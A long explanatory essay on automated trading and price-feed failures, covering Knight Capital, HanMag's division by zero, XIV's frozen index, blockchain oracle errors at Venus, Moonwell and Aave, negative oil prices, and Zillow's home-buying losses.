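Knight made about 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by over 10%. Its buying helped raise the prices it paid, and its short selling helped lower the prices it received, so it lost money when it had to close these positions.

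Knight's staff made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers as well.

A deployment fault alone caused the loss. No forecast was wrong and no market data were old, so a perfect model of share prices would not have reduced the loss.

### Warnings and limits that blocked nothing

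Knight had about an hour and a half of warning. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails about some early orders, each mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Knight also had a limit that would have caught the problem almost at once. The unwanted trades went into an internal account with a position limit of $2 million. Knight's final positions totaled $6.65 billion, long and short combined. If they had built up at a steady rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second.

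But the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight relied on people to watch positions on a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits and gave no automatic alerts. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy and showed wrong figures. Senior staff saw the account growing soon after the market opened, but it held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

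The router's only price control limited orders to prices within 9.5% of the market. It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 orders.

Power Peg's share count had also been a limit, but it was part of the program it was supposed to stop, so a single code change in 2005 broke the program and removed the limit. A *pre-trade limit* outside the router would have survived that change and needed no information about Power Peg. It could have compared the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next purchase is wrong, whatever the reason.

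A dollar limit would also have worked, though less precisely. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If an automatic block had stopped them at $100 million, the same percentage loss would have been about $7 million. But a firm that handles a tenth of American share trading needs large limits for its ordinary business, and large limits don't stop small errors. Checking each order's trades against the size of the order avoids this problem, because the order's size is the right limit.

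One of Knight's trading groups already had controls that automatically shut down some strategies when their profits or losses passed a limit, but the firm had not put such a control on the router.

### The market access rule

American regulators already required this kind of control before Knight's accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect on 14 July 2011. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or with their own money.

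The broker's financial controls must be able to block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also be able to block an order that looks like a mistake, because its price or size is out of range or it seems to duplicate an earlier order. The check for mistakes has to cover bursts of orders over a short period as well as single orders, since each of a million orders for 100 shares can look normal.

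The broker must also have controls for legal requirements, such as the rules on short selling. It must keep a written description of its controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

The SEC found failures in almost all of this.

| What the rule requires | What Knight had in August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Block orders that pass a capital limit | Position limits that people had to watch on a slow screen |
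| Block mistaken and duplicate orders | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate check as they left it |
| Describe the controls in writing | An incomplete description, partly inaccurate |
| Review whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a fault in the router |
| Annual certification by the chief executive | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it did comply |

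In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant. According to SEC (2013), the case was the agency's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably added little to the incentive to avoid another accident. Its main use was to show other brokers what the SEC expected. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, advised them to consider whether their own controls and certificates would pass.

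The SEC argued that simple precautions would have prevented the loss. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and somebody could have read the emails. This is right, but one can find such a precaution after any accident, and a firm can't take all of them in advance. The more convincing criticism is that Knight had seen a similar accident less than a year before and learned little from it.

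In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend using test data. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks kept using the test data to set live prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Stale data did cause this loss. Knight responded by limiting the system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a line about test data to a checklist. These were sensible repairs to one system, but the firm did not ask whether its other systems could detect old data, or what would stop a different system from sending bad orders.

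A weakness of the rule is that it requires controls "reasonably designed" to work but lets the broker choose the numerical limits. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly checked that existing controls worked as intended, and had not asked what would happen if SMARS failed. The rule also might not have stopped the fund company's sale on 6 May 2010, because the company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, could afford to, and sent orders that were individually unremarkable.

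Knight survived the accident with emergency money from investors, but it lost its independence in July 2013, when its parent merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm.

### HanMag's division by zero

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean broker that traded options on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large Korean companies. In March 2013 it licensed software that placed its options orders automatically. Each morning before the market opened, somebody entered settings such as interest rates.

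On 12 December 2013, one of these settings was wrong. Asia Business Daily's report on the later court cases, *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*, says that the employee responsible had entered the number of remaining days divided by zero, instead of by 365, for the interest calculation.

HanMag's program began placing orders at terrible prices. Just after the opening, traders could sell one call option (a right to buy the index at 225 points) for 32.5 points or buy it for 34.55. The program placed orders to sell it for 0.51 or buy it for 62.65. Each point was worth 500,000 won, so selling one option at 0.51 instead of 32.5 lost about 16 million won, or roughly $15,000.

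According to Euro2day, HanMag said it had sent 36,100 orders by mistake. Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that the system was shut down 143 seconds after the first error. HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, about $44 million. NYIF's *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures* puts the firm's own capital at 20 billion won. If the firm lost money at a steady rate, it was insolvent after about a minute.

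### How a bad trade can look like free money

Nobody has published the program's formula, so exactly how the wrong setting led to the bad orders remains uncertain. A standard options trade shows how such an error could cause bad orders.

A *box* is a set of four options that together pay a fixed amount. A trader buys a call at 225 and a put at 230, and sells a call at 230 and a put at 225. Wherever the index finishes, the four options together pay exactly 5 points. A box is therefore like a loan that repays 5 points on a known date, and only the interest until that date affects its value today:

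value = 5 × e^(−*r* × *T*)

Here *r* is the interest rate and *T* is the remaining time in years. With 30 days left and interest at 3%, *T* is 30/365 and the box is worth 4.99 points. If *T* is 30/0, most programming languages either stop with an error or, under the usual standard for decimal arithmetic, set *T* to infinity and continue. In the second case, the formula gives the box a value of zero, as if the 5 points were due infinitely far in the future.

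The program now counts any price above zero as a profit. It would sell the box for 1 point and record a gain of 1, when it had lost almost 4. An error of this kind could also explain why HanMag placed orders on both sides of the same option. The program has to sell the 225 call to sell the box above, but it has to buy that call to sell a box with options at 220 and 225.

A wrong valuation alone should not have produced an offer at 0.51 when the market was at 32.5, since even a trader who thinks something is worthless should ask for the going price. But the software had no minimum price for sales or maximum price for purchases. It used only previous quotes and the best current ones, so it would not have rejected the best bid even if that bid was absurdly low.

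Like Knight's loss, this was a deployment fault, because the setting should have been 365 but was zero in the live system. The wrong value had the same effect as extreme miscalibration. A simple test before the market opened would have exposed it by showing a large, certain profit in almost every option on the list, which is more likely to be a mistake than a real opportunity.

### Who paid for the mistake

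Most of the firms that had profited from HanMag's orders gave the money back. But Cassia Capital, a hedge fund in Singapore, kept its gain of about 36 billion won, which accounted for most of HanMag's loss.

HanMag asked the Korea Exchange to delay settlement, but the next day the exchange paid the other traders from a fund that all its member firms paid into. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that every member lost part of its contribution while the exchange paid nothing. According to the account Euro2day carried, foreign banks complained that most exchanges would have cancelled the trades while they established what had happened. An official at the exchange replied that HanMag had applied to cancel only one order.

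A court declared HanMag bankrupt in February 2015. The state deposit insurer, acting for HanMag's creditors, sued Cassia for 10 billion won. Korean law normally lets someone cancel a contract made by mistake. If the mistake was grossly negligent, they can cancel only if the other side knew of it and exploited it. The insurer pointed out that Cassia had placed about 100 orders at prices where no sensible trade would happen, apparently waiting for somebody's error.

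The Supreme Court rejected the claim in April 2023. Cassia had placed many of its orders before the market opened and traded the same way before and after that day, so it had not reacted to HanMag's mistake in particular. Cassia said the orders were meant to limit its losses if prices moved suddenly. The insurer's suspicion may still have been right in a general sense, since a standing offer at an absurd price costs little and pays well whenever anyone's program goes wrong.

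On the same day, the court ruled that HanMag's estate owed the exchange 41.1 billion won. According to Bizhankook, the estate had only 3.4 billion won left to pay the debt.

In January 2014, about five weeks after the accident, Korea's Financial Services Commission announced its *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions*, which called for stronger controls inside brokers, a permitted price range around the latest trade, and power for the exchange to cancel dangerous trades. The exchange set the range at 1% to 5%, depending on the product, from September 2014. In 2016 it added a *kill switch*, which lets a broker cancel all its waiting orders and block new ones.

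The price range would have protected HanMag better than the kill switch, because a range can reject the first bad order. HanMag's staff stopped the system after 143 seconds, but by then the firm had lost more than twice its capital. But the range has to be tied to something stable. If every trade resets it, a program can lower the price 5% at a time and get from 32.5 points to 0.51 in about 80 trades, and HanMag's program was sending about 250 orders a second.

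## 2018 to 2026: frozen and wrong price feeds

Companies that publish prices run checks similar to the Korea Exchange's price range. These checks are useful except when a price that looks like a mistake is correct. On 5 February 2018, one check hid the collapse of XIV, an investment that made money when the American stock market was calm. In May 2022, another helped borrowers take millions of dollars from lending programs on blockchains.

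### How XIV worked

The *VIX* is an index, calculated from option prices, of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to fluctuate over the next 30 days. Traders can't buy the VIX itself, but they can buy and sell VIX futures. XIV was an *exchange-traded note*, a debt issued by Credit Suisse that traded on Nasdaq like a share. Each day, it returned the opposite of the percentage change in an index of short-term VIX futures, so if the index fell by 1%, XIV gained 1%.

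XIV generally rose from 2010 to early 2018 because markets were mostly calm. Its prospectus warned that the notes were for short-term trading and that their long-term expected value was zero. Many investors still used products of this kind for long-term bets on low volatility, according to *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

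A fund designed to deliver the opposite of a daily return must reset its position every day. Suppose it is worth $1 billion and is short $1 billion of futures, and the futures then rise by 50%. The fund has lost $500 million, so it is worth $500 million, but its short position has grown to $1.5 billion. To bring the short position back in line with its value, it must buy back $1 billion of futures.

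Funds that bet on rising volatility have to buy too. The table compares the inverse fund with one that promises twice the daily return of the futures.

| After a 50% rise in futures | Inverse fund | Double fund |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the fund, from $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $2 billion |
| Futures position before trading | $1.5 billion short | $3 billion long |
| Position it needs | $0.5 billion short | $4 billion long |
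| Futures it must buy | $1 billion | $1 billion |

For both funds, the purchase is twice the fund's starting value multiplied by the rise in futures. The funds place the same order at the same time of day, even though their investors have opposite views of the market.

The purchases then raise the price further. Suppose each $1 billion of buying adds 20 percentage points to the rise. If *A* is the inverse fund's starting value in billions of dollars, then

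total rise = rise from news + 0.2 × 2 × *A* × total rise

If news raises futures by 30%, the total rise is 50% when the fund starts at $1 billion and 150% when it starts at $2 billion. The larger fund loses everything once the price has doubled, because its short position is as large as the fund itself. A fund that has grown can therefore fail in a shock it would have survived when it was smaller.

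### The afternoon of 5 February 2018

The S&P 500 fell by about 4% that Monday. The VIX rose by 20 points, its largest daily increase since the 1987 crash.

By the end of regular trading at 4 p.m., XIV's calculated value had dropped by a third, from $108.37 to $72.59, which means the futures index had risen by a third. The two XIV values come from the Second Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), which takes its facts from the complaint of the XIV investors who sued. BIS counted about $4 billion in the main inverse and leveraged products at the end of 2017. If these products were all of the two types in the table, they needed to buy roughly $2.6 billion of futures.

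They had to do so just before 4:15 p.m., when they published their daily values, and other traders knew it. Traders appear to have started bidding up the futures at about 3:30, much as hedge funds had sold ahead of the portfolio insurers in 1987. In one minute, at 4:08, 115,862 contracts traded, about a quarter of the entire market. By 4:15, XIV's calculated value was just over $4, 96% below Friday's.

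The fall in shares alone does not explain well why the VIX rose so much. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, notes that measures of volatility for interest rates and currencies moved much less. The BIS used a model to estimate that the rise in the VIX far exceeded the change in expected volatility. Augustin, Cheng and Van den Bergen, in a later journal article summarised by the CFA Institute, also attribute the rise to the products' purchases in a market where they held a large share of the contracts.

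The investors accuse Credit Suisse of planning the collapse. They say it bought more than 105,000 futures contracts within 15 minutes of the close, after seeing similar purchases squeeze the market in 2011, 2015 and 2016. It had also offered 16.3 million new notes a week earlier. A bank hedging its debts would have bought futures whether or not it wanted XIV to fail, so the purchases are weak evidence of its intentions. The earlier squeezes are better evidence that it could have foreseen the danger. The case was still open in March 2026, when the investors filed their *Consolidated Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (Cohen Milstein, 2026).

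### The index that stood still

Investors could follow XIV's *indicative value*, an estimate of what the note was worth. A calculation agent was supposed to update it every 15 seconds, using the futures index, which S&P Dow Jones Indices published.

The index had a quality check called Auto Hold. If a new value crossed a set threshold, the system kept publishing the previous one until the index came back within the threshold or an employee released the hold. This protects users from a mistyped or corrupted price that disappears a moment later, but on 5 February the price changes were real and did not reverse.

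The first hold began at 4:09:40 p.m., according to the SEC's *Plan of Distribution* for compensating investors. The complaint lists the XIV values that investors then saw.

| Time | Published value of XIV |
|---|---|
| 4:09:48 p.m. | $27.09 |
| 4:12:33 p.m. | $27.20 |
| 4:13:03 p.m. | $24.89 |
| 4:38:34 p.m. | $24.70 |
| 5:09:05 p.m. | $4.22 |

For most of that hour, the note was really worth $4.22 to $4.40.

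An employee could have ended the hold at any time. But the company was short of staff that day, and it had told the manager responsible to prioritize end-of-day checks on many indices over monitoring this one live, according to Mayer Brown's *Index Provider Settles With The SEC* (2021). The published data did not show that a hold was in force. Even Credit Suisse did not learn of the feature until it asked about the index after the close.

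The SEC (2021) charged S&P Dow Jones Indices with failing to disclose the Auto Hold and publishing stale values as a result. The company paid a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles Charges against Index Provider Related to Publication of Volatility-Related Index*, she thought the law did not cover a company that had neither issued nor sold the notes, though she was open to discussing new rules for index providers. Her legal objection is reasonable, but it leaves investors dependent on an index whose publisher has no legal duty to them.

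The 1987 share index also mixed old prices with new ones, because many shares had not yet opened for trading. In 2018 the futures were trading, and the publisher had current prices but did not use them.

### What the buying cost, and what the frozen number cost

News reports often gave a single loss for XIV, but the futures purchases and the frozen index harmed different people.

Investors held nearly 15 million notes and lost about $1.6 billion when the price fell from $108.37 to $4.22 (in their lawsuit, they put the total at $1.8 billion). They estimated in their complaint that a 4% fall in shares should have raised VIX futures by 15% to 25%, which would have taken $16 to $27 off each note anyway. On that estimate, the funds' purchases and the trading around them caused about three-quarters or more of the loss. The investors have an interest in a low estimate of the normal rise, but unless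 theirs is far too low, most of the loss still came from the buying.

The frozen number could not have caused those losses, since the futures had already risen. It harmed people who bought XIV between 4:09 and 5:09 p.m. According to the complaint, they spent more than $700 million. The SEC's staff found that the notes traded at $35 to $92.50 in that hour. Credit Suisse eventually redeemed them at $5.99, so buyers who held until then lost 83% to 94%.

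The total of those purchases overstates the harm. At those prices, $700 million buys between 7.6 million and 20 million notes, and only 15 million existed, so some buyers probably sold again within the hour. Each purchase also spared a seller the same loss. The frozen number therefore mostly shifted losses from sellers to buyers and added little to the total.

Even the lowest price buyers paid was well above the frozen value of $24 to $27, so they cannot simply have trusted the published value. Some may never have looked at it, and others may have expected XIV to recover once volatility fell.

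A recovery was possible only if XIV survived, and the frozen indicative value misled buyers about whether it would. Credit Suisse could terminate the notes if the indicative value fell to $21.67, or 20% of the previous day's close. The true value fell below that level at about 4:09, but the published value stayed a few dollars above it for an hour, so a buyer who checked would have concluded that the notes were safe.

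Credit Suisse announced the next day that it would terminate the XIV notes. According to the complaint, XIV would have been worth about $31 a month later, so investors also lost the chance of a partial recovery, like the funds that sold out in August 2007. The penalty became a fund for investors harmed in that hour, and the SEC ordered $9.05 million paid from it in September 2023, according to NYU SEED, a database of enforcement cases. That was about 1.3% of what the buyers had reportedly spent.

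### Borrowing against worthless tokens

Blockchain lenders such as Venus are programs that make loans without a human loan officer. A borrower deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral and can borrow others, up to a set fraction of the deposit's value. The program gets that value from a price feed, called an *oracle*. If the collateral's value falls too far, anyone may repay part of the loan and take some of the collateral at a discount. This is called *liquidation*, and automated traders compete to do it.

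In May 2022 LUNA, the token of the Terra blockchain, lost almost all its value within days. Venus Protocol took LUNA's price from a Chainlink price feed. According to Venus's post-mortem, the feed stopped at its built-in minimum of $0.107 at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May. LUNA's market price kept falling, to about $0.01, but Venus continued to accept the token at nearly eleven times that price.

Suppose a borrower buys a million LUNA for $10,000 and deposits them. Venus values them at $107,000 and lends, say, $59,000 in other currencies. The borrower keeps the loan, abandons the LUNA and makes $49,000. The borrower doesn't need to predict any price, and can repeat the trade until Venus runs out of money to lend or somebody stops it.

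Venus first reported that two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA, valued by Venus at over $24 million, and borrowed about $13.5 million. At one cent each, the tokens were worth $2.3 million, about $11.2 million less than the loans. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) gives a similar figure. The later post-mortem lists three accounts and puts the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

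These accounts borrowed about 55 cents per dollar of stated collateral, so abandoning the loan would be profitable only if the true price fell below 55% of the stated one. For LUNA, that threshold was about 5.9 cents. The safety margin the lender kept for ordinary price falls therefore also protected it from an old price for a while. Venus noticed the difference about four hours after the feed stopped, when LUNA was already at about a cent, and paused lending nearly two hours after that.

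Venus planned to cover the shortfall from a $15 million fund. Blizz Finance, a smaller lender, had no such reserve. It lost everything it held, about $8.3 million, and its developers did not intend to reopen it, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* explains that Blizz could not react in time because of a timelock, a compulsory delay before changes take effect. Timelocks protect depositors from sudden, dishonest changes to the program, but they also delay repairs.

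Both lenders blamed Chainlink for pausing the feed. Chainlink replied that an automatic circuit breaker had worked as designed, and described the precautions other lenders took. Rekt faults both sides, which seems right. Chainlink could have lowered the feed's minimum price as LUNA collapsed, and the lenders could have refused to lend against a price that had stopped updating. To detect that, they only needed to compare the time of the last update with the current time.

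### When a true price looks like a mistake

In both 2018 and 2022, a safeguard against bad prices rejected correct ones. Auto Hold treated a large jump as an error. The LUNA feed had a minimum price that must have seemed too low to ever be reached when it was set. Each safeguard left the last acceptable price in place, and people and programs used it as if it were current.

A filter that rejects unusual prices can be right almost every time and still be dangerous. Suppose a feed reports 50 wildly wrong prices a year, and the market really moves that much once in ten years. Over those ten years, a filter that rejects every such price is right 500 times out of 501. It fails only on the day of the real move, when prices are changing most and using an old one does the most damage.

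Later readings help to separate errors from real moves. If an index reads 100, then 180, then 101, the 180 was probably a mistake, but if the third reading is 185, the rise is probably real. A filter that compares every reading with the last value it accepted will reject both 180 and 185, and will keep rejecting correct values for as long as the market stays high. HanMag's program could have defeated a price range that moved with every trade, but a reference price that never moves is no better. A filter can avoid both problems by checking unusual readings against a second source, such as trades in the futures themselves.

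What a system does while the check is under way matters at least as much. Repeating the last price implies that nothing has changed, even if it looks like the cautious choice. Marking the value as held would have warned XIV's buyers and taken almost no effort. A lender can stop making new loans against a token whose price is in doubt. After the loss, Venus planned to alert its staff and switch to a backup feed whenever a feed stopped or differed too much from another source. If the affected market had no backup, Venus planned to pause it.

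Pausing can also lose money if the lender stops liquidations as well as new loans during a real crash, because bad loans get worse while it waits. Market makers faced a similar difficulty in the Flash Crash. But a single lender with a frozen feed loses much less by refusing new loans for an hour than by lending against worthless collateral.

### Moonwell reads a ratio as a price

Moonwell, another blockchain lender, had the opposite problem on 15 February 2026, when it accepted a price that was plainly wrong.

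The token involved was cbETH, which represents ether deposited through the exchange Coinbase and was worth about 1.12 ether. To value it in dollars, a program has to multiply that figure by the dollar price of ether. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) reports that a change to Moonwell's price feeds left out this step, so Moonwell valued cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

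Safe loans suddenly seemed to have almost no collateral. If a borrower had one cbETH and a debt of $1,500, a liquidation program could repay about $1 of the debt and take the whole token.

| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Liquidator pays $1 and receives $2,200 | +$2,199 |
| Borrower loses $2,200 of collateral but no longer has to repay $1,500 | −$700 |
| Moonwell is left with a debt that has no collateral | −$1,499 |

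The figures in the table are for a borrower who does not repay the remaining $1,499. Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, and Moonwell ended up with about $1.78 million of bad debt. The error also let people borrow cbETH, worth $2,200 per token, against a few dollars of other collateral.

This was a deployment fault. The ratio was current and probably correct, but the program treated it as a dollar price, much as AXA Rosenberg's optimizer had mixed up percentages and decimals. Moonwell's error was obvious within minutes, unlike AXA Rosenberg's, but liquidation programs acted even sooner.

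The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) names Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author of the code. The model's involvement does not explain why the error reached live lending. Moonwell's governance process had approved the change, as CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) notes, and human programmers have made unit errors for decades. Comparing the new feed with the old one before the switch would have shown a 99.9% fall, whoever wrote the code. Moonwell also had a recent reason to check, because a wrong price for a different asset had cost it almost $3.7 million in November 2025, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

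An alarm for sudden price changes would have caught Moonwell's error, but the same kind of alarm had rejected XIV's true value. Comparing each value with a second source would have shown which one was wrong, because cbETH was still trading at about $2,200, while VIX futures really had doubled in price.

### Smaller errors at Aave and Venus

A much smaller error in a price feed can also do damage. In March 2026, Aave, a large blockchain lender, valued a token called wstETH about 2.85% too low, which led to about $26 million of liquidations (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*). Like cbETH, wstETH represents deposited ether and slowly gains value against it. Aave capped how fast the exchange rate between the two could rise, to guard against manipulated prices.

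The cap starts from a recorded ratio and allows for growth since the date of the record. Miller reports that Aave's ratio and date did not match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the token was worth 1.20 ether a year ago and the cap allows growth of 3% a year. The cap today should be 1.236 ether. If the system attaches today's date to the old ratio, it allows no growth and sets the cap at 1.20, about 2.9% too low. This safeguard also rejected a true price, in this case because its own data was stale.

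An error of 2.85% matters only to borrowers who are already close to liquidation. If a lender liquidates loans above 95% of the collateral's value, a loan at 93% is safe. Understating the collateral's value by 2.85% raises that loan to 95.7%, which is enough to liquidate it, but the error would not have set off an alarm set for moves of 10% or 20%.

Venus received wrong prices from a Chainlink feed again in October 2025, more than three years after the LUNA loss. During a sharp fall in cryptocurrency prices, the feed for a token called CAKE differed from the market price for about an hour and a half. Chaos Labs' *Market Volatility Risk Update* (2025), a report by the firm that monitored Venus's risks, attributes about $1.1 million of the lender's $1.38 million of bad debt to this difference. It also estimates that Venus earned over $2.6 million from liquidation bonuses and interest in the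 same episode. Venus therefore came out about $1.2 million ahead, which gave it less reason to pay for a better feed.

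## 2020 and 2021: markets outside the models' experience

XIV's index and the LUNA feed rejected prices that were unlikely but possible. On Monday, 20 April 2020, the price of an American oil future fell below zero, which many systems treated as impossible, and settled at minus $37.63 a barrel.

The contract was for May delivery of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American grade of crude oil, and it was due to expire the next day. Anyone still holding it at expiry had to take delivery of the oil. According to Bloomberg's *Interactive Brokers fined $1.75 million for lapses when oil fell* (2021), traders blamed the fall on storage problems and the economic slowdown caused by the coronavirus. An owner with nowhere to store the oil had to pay somebody else to take the contract.

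### Why the usual option formula fails below zero

Fischer Black adapted the Black-Scholes formula to futures in 1976. In his version, a call option is worth

call = e^(−*rT*) × [*F* × N(*d*₁) − *K* × N(*d*₂)]

where *d*₁ = [ln(*F*/*K*) + ½*s*²*T*] / (*s*√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *s*√*T*

*F* is the futures price and *K* is the price at which the option's owner can buy. The other symbols mean the same as in the portfolio insurers' formula.

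The formula fails for negative prices because it uses ln(*F*/*K*), and a negative number has no logarithm. It uses a logarithm because Black assumed that prices move by percentages. A price that halves every day gets closer to zero but never reaches it, so even when oil costs $20, the formula treats a future negative price as impossible.

The French mathematician Louis Bachelier had published a different model in 1900, in which prices move by amounts of money. His formula is

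call = e^(−*rT*) × [(*F* − *K*) × N(*d*) + *v*√*T* × n(*d*)], where *d* = (*F* − *K*) / (*v*√*T*)

Here *v* is volatility in dollars a year, and n(*d*) is the height of the normal curve at *d*. The formula subtracts the two prices instead of dividing them, so it works whether they are positive or negative. In both models, the put is worth e^(−*rT*) × (*K* − *F*) more than the call.

The table shows the value of the right to sell oil at $10 a barrel in one month. The calculations use a zero interest rate and a volatility of 100% a year for the Black model and $20 a year for the Bachelier model. These volatilities are about the same when oil costs $20.

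| Futures price | Value under Black | Value under Bachelier |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| $5 | $5.01 | $5.62 |
| −$10 | no answer | $20.00 |

Under Black's formula, the seller of a put with a $10 strike price can't lose more than $10 a barrel. At a price of minus $37.63, the seller loses $47.63 a barrel. The error matters to a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and uses such formulas to decide how much margin to demand.

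The exchange's owner, CME Group, had foreseen the danger. On 8 April, CME Clearing (2020) told its members that it might switch to Bachelier's model if any WTI future settled between $8 and $11. It already used the model for options on the difference between two prices, which can easily be negative. But futures settle only once a day, and the May contract went from above that range to far below zero between one settlement and the next, on 20 April. The next day, CME Clearing announced in *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model* (2020) that it would use the model from 22 April.

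One weakness of Bachelier's formula is that somebody has to keep adjusting its volatility parameter as the price level changes. A volatility of $20 a year is 100% when oil costs $20, but only 20% when it costs $100. The switch to Bachelier's formula lasted about four months. On 31 August, CME Clearing went back to Black's formula or Whaley's, depending on the product, as it announced in *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology* (2020).

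### Interactive Brokers and the minus sign

The American broker Interactive Brokers did not let its customers hold the main oil contract close to expiry, but they could hold two similar contracts that paid out in cash and used the main contract's settlement price. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (CFTC, 2021), describes two faults in how the firm's software handled these two contracts. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

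The first fault was in the price feed, which rejected negative prices as errors. Customers could not see the true price on their screens or enter orders with a negative price limit. Once the price was below zero, they could not place orders to close their positions. The firm's credit system normally sells a customer's positions automatically when the account runs short of margin. It received no negative prices, so it overstated the value of these accounts and did not trigger any sales.

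The second fault let customers take on too much risk before the price reached zero. To buy one of the two contracts, a customer had to deposit either the firm's usual margin of $8,462.50 or the full value of the contract, whichever was less. The required deposit therefore shrank as oil got cheaper. The contract covered 1,000 barrels, so at $1 a barrel a customer needed only $1,000 to buy a contract that went on to lose $38,630. The CFTC found that customers could open more than three times as many contracts as the usual margin would have allowed. The rule would have been sensible if prices could not be negative, because a buyer could then lose no more than the contract's full value.

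Both faults came from the assumption, also made in Black's formula, that prices could not fall below zero. In the margin system, the word "lesser" implied this assumption, so nobody had to state it as a forecast.

CME had published warnings about negative prices on 3, 8 and 15 April, and the last one offered firms a chance to test their systems. Interactive Brokers was already changing its code and had begun testing it, but the old settings were still live on 20 April, so its price feed left customers and the credit system with stale data. The margin flaw was older, and the firm discovered it only when it reviewed that day's trades.

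Interactive Brokers had only seventeen days to change its trading system, and Knight Capital had shown the danger of rushing a release. A simpler precaution, which didn't require predicting how low oil could go, was to restrict trading in contracts close to expiry. The firm already kept customers out of expiring contracts that required delivery. After the accident it extended similar restrictions to contracts that settle in cash, and barred new positions in the last five trading days.

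The firm told the CFTC that it had compensated 272 customers for more than $82.57 million, an average of about $300,000. It made the offer to customers who had held their positions to settlement and had been logged in at some point between 2:08 and 2:30 p.m., while prices were negative. The offer covered the whole loss from zero down to minus $37.63. The compensation was probably more than the software had cost them, because some would have held on anyway and others would have sold at a price well below zero.

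The CFTC counted these payments as restitution and added a penalty of $1.75 million. Commissioner Dawn Stump agreed that the firm had broken the rules, but pointed out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Dawn D. Stump* (2021) that it received no credit for reporting itself. Bloomberg reported the firm's own figure of $102 million paid to customers, while Fathi, in *Interactive Brokers pays $1.75M over platform failure during oil crash*, put the customer losses the firm covered at $104 million. Either figure is more than fifty times the penalty.

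### Renaissance's two results

It is hard to tell from outside why a hedge fund's model lost money. Renaissance Technologies, an American quantitative firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, runs funds for outside investors and another, Medallion, mainly for its own staff. In 2020, the funds for outside investors lost heavily while Medallion made money.

American shares fell by about a third between February and March 2020 and had recovered by August. In such a year, a fund can suffer most of the fall and miss most of the recovery if it adjusts its *hedge* (a short position meant to offset losses on its shares) too late. Suppose the market falls by 30% and then rises by 40%, ending 2% down. A fund that owns the market and always hedges half of it loses 15% and then gains 20%, ending 2% up. Another fund hedges only 20% during the fall, because data from calm markets have understated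 the risk. It then hedges 80% during the recovery, because the latest data suggest the risk is high. That fund loses 24% and then gains only 8%, ending about 18% down, although its average hedge is also half.

The numbers are invented and do not show that this happened at Renaissance. The firm keeps its models and the size of its hedges secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set a parameter badly or had a good strategy in a bad year, or whether people overrode the models. The contrast with Medallion makes general incompetence an unlikely explanation, but it does not identify the cause because the funds trade in different ways.

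### Zillow buys houses

Zillow, an American property website, is best known for its automatic estimates of what houses are worth. In 2018 it began buying houses through a business called Zillow Offers. It renovated and resold them, hoping to earn a small margin on a large number of sales.

Zillow told shareholders in a letter, quoted by WRAL TechWire, that it wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". A market maker in shares may hold them for seconds, but Zillow had to forecast house prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep the return on each house within two percentage points of its target.

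On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not finished buying, because it could not easily withdraw its offers.

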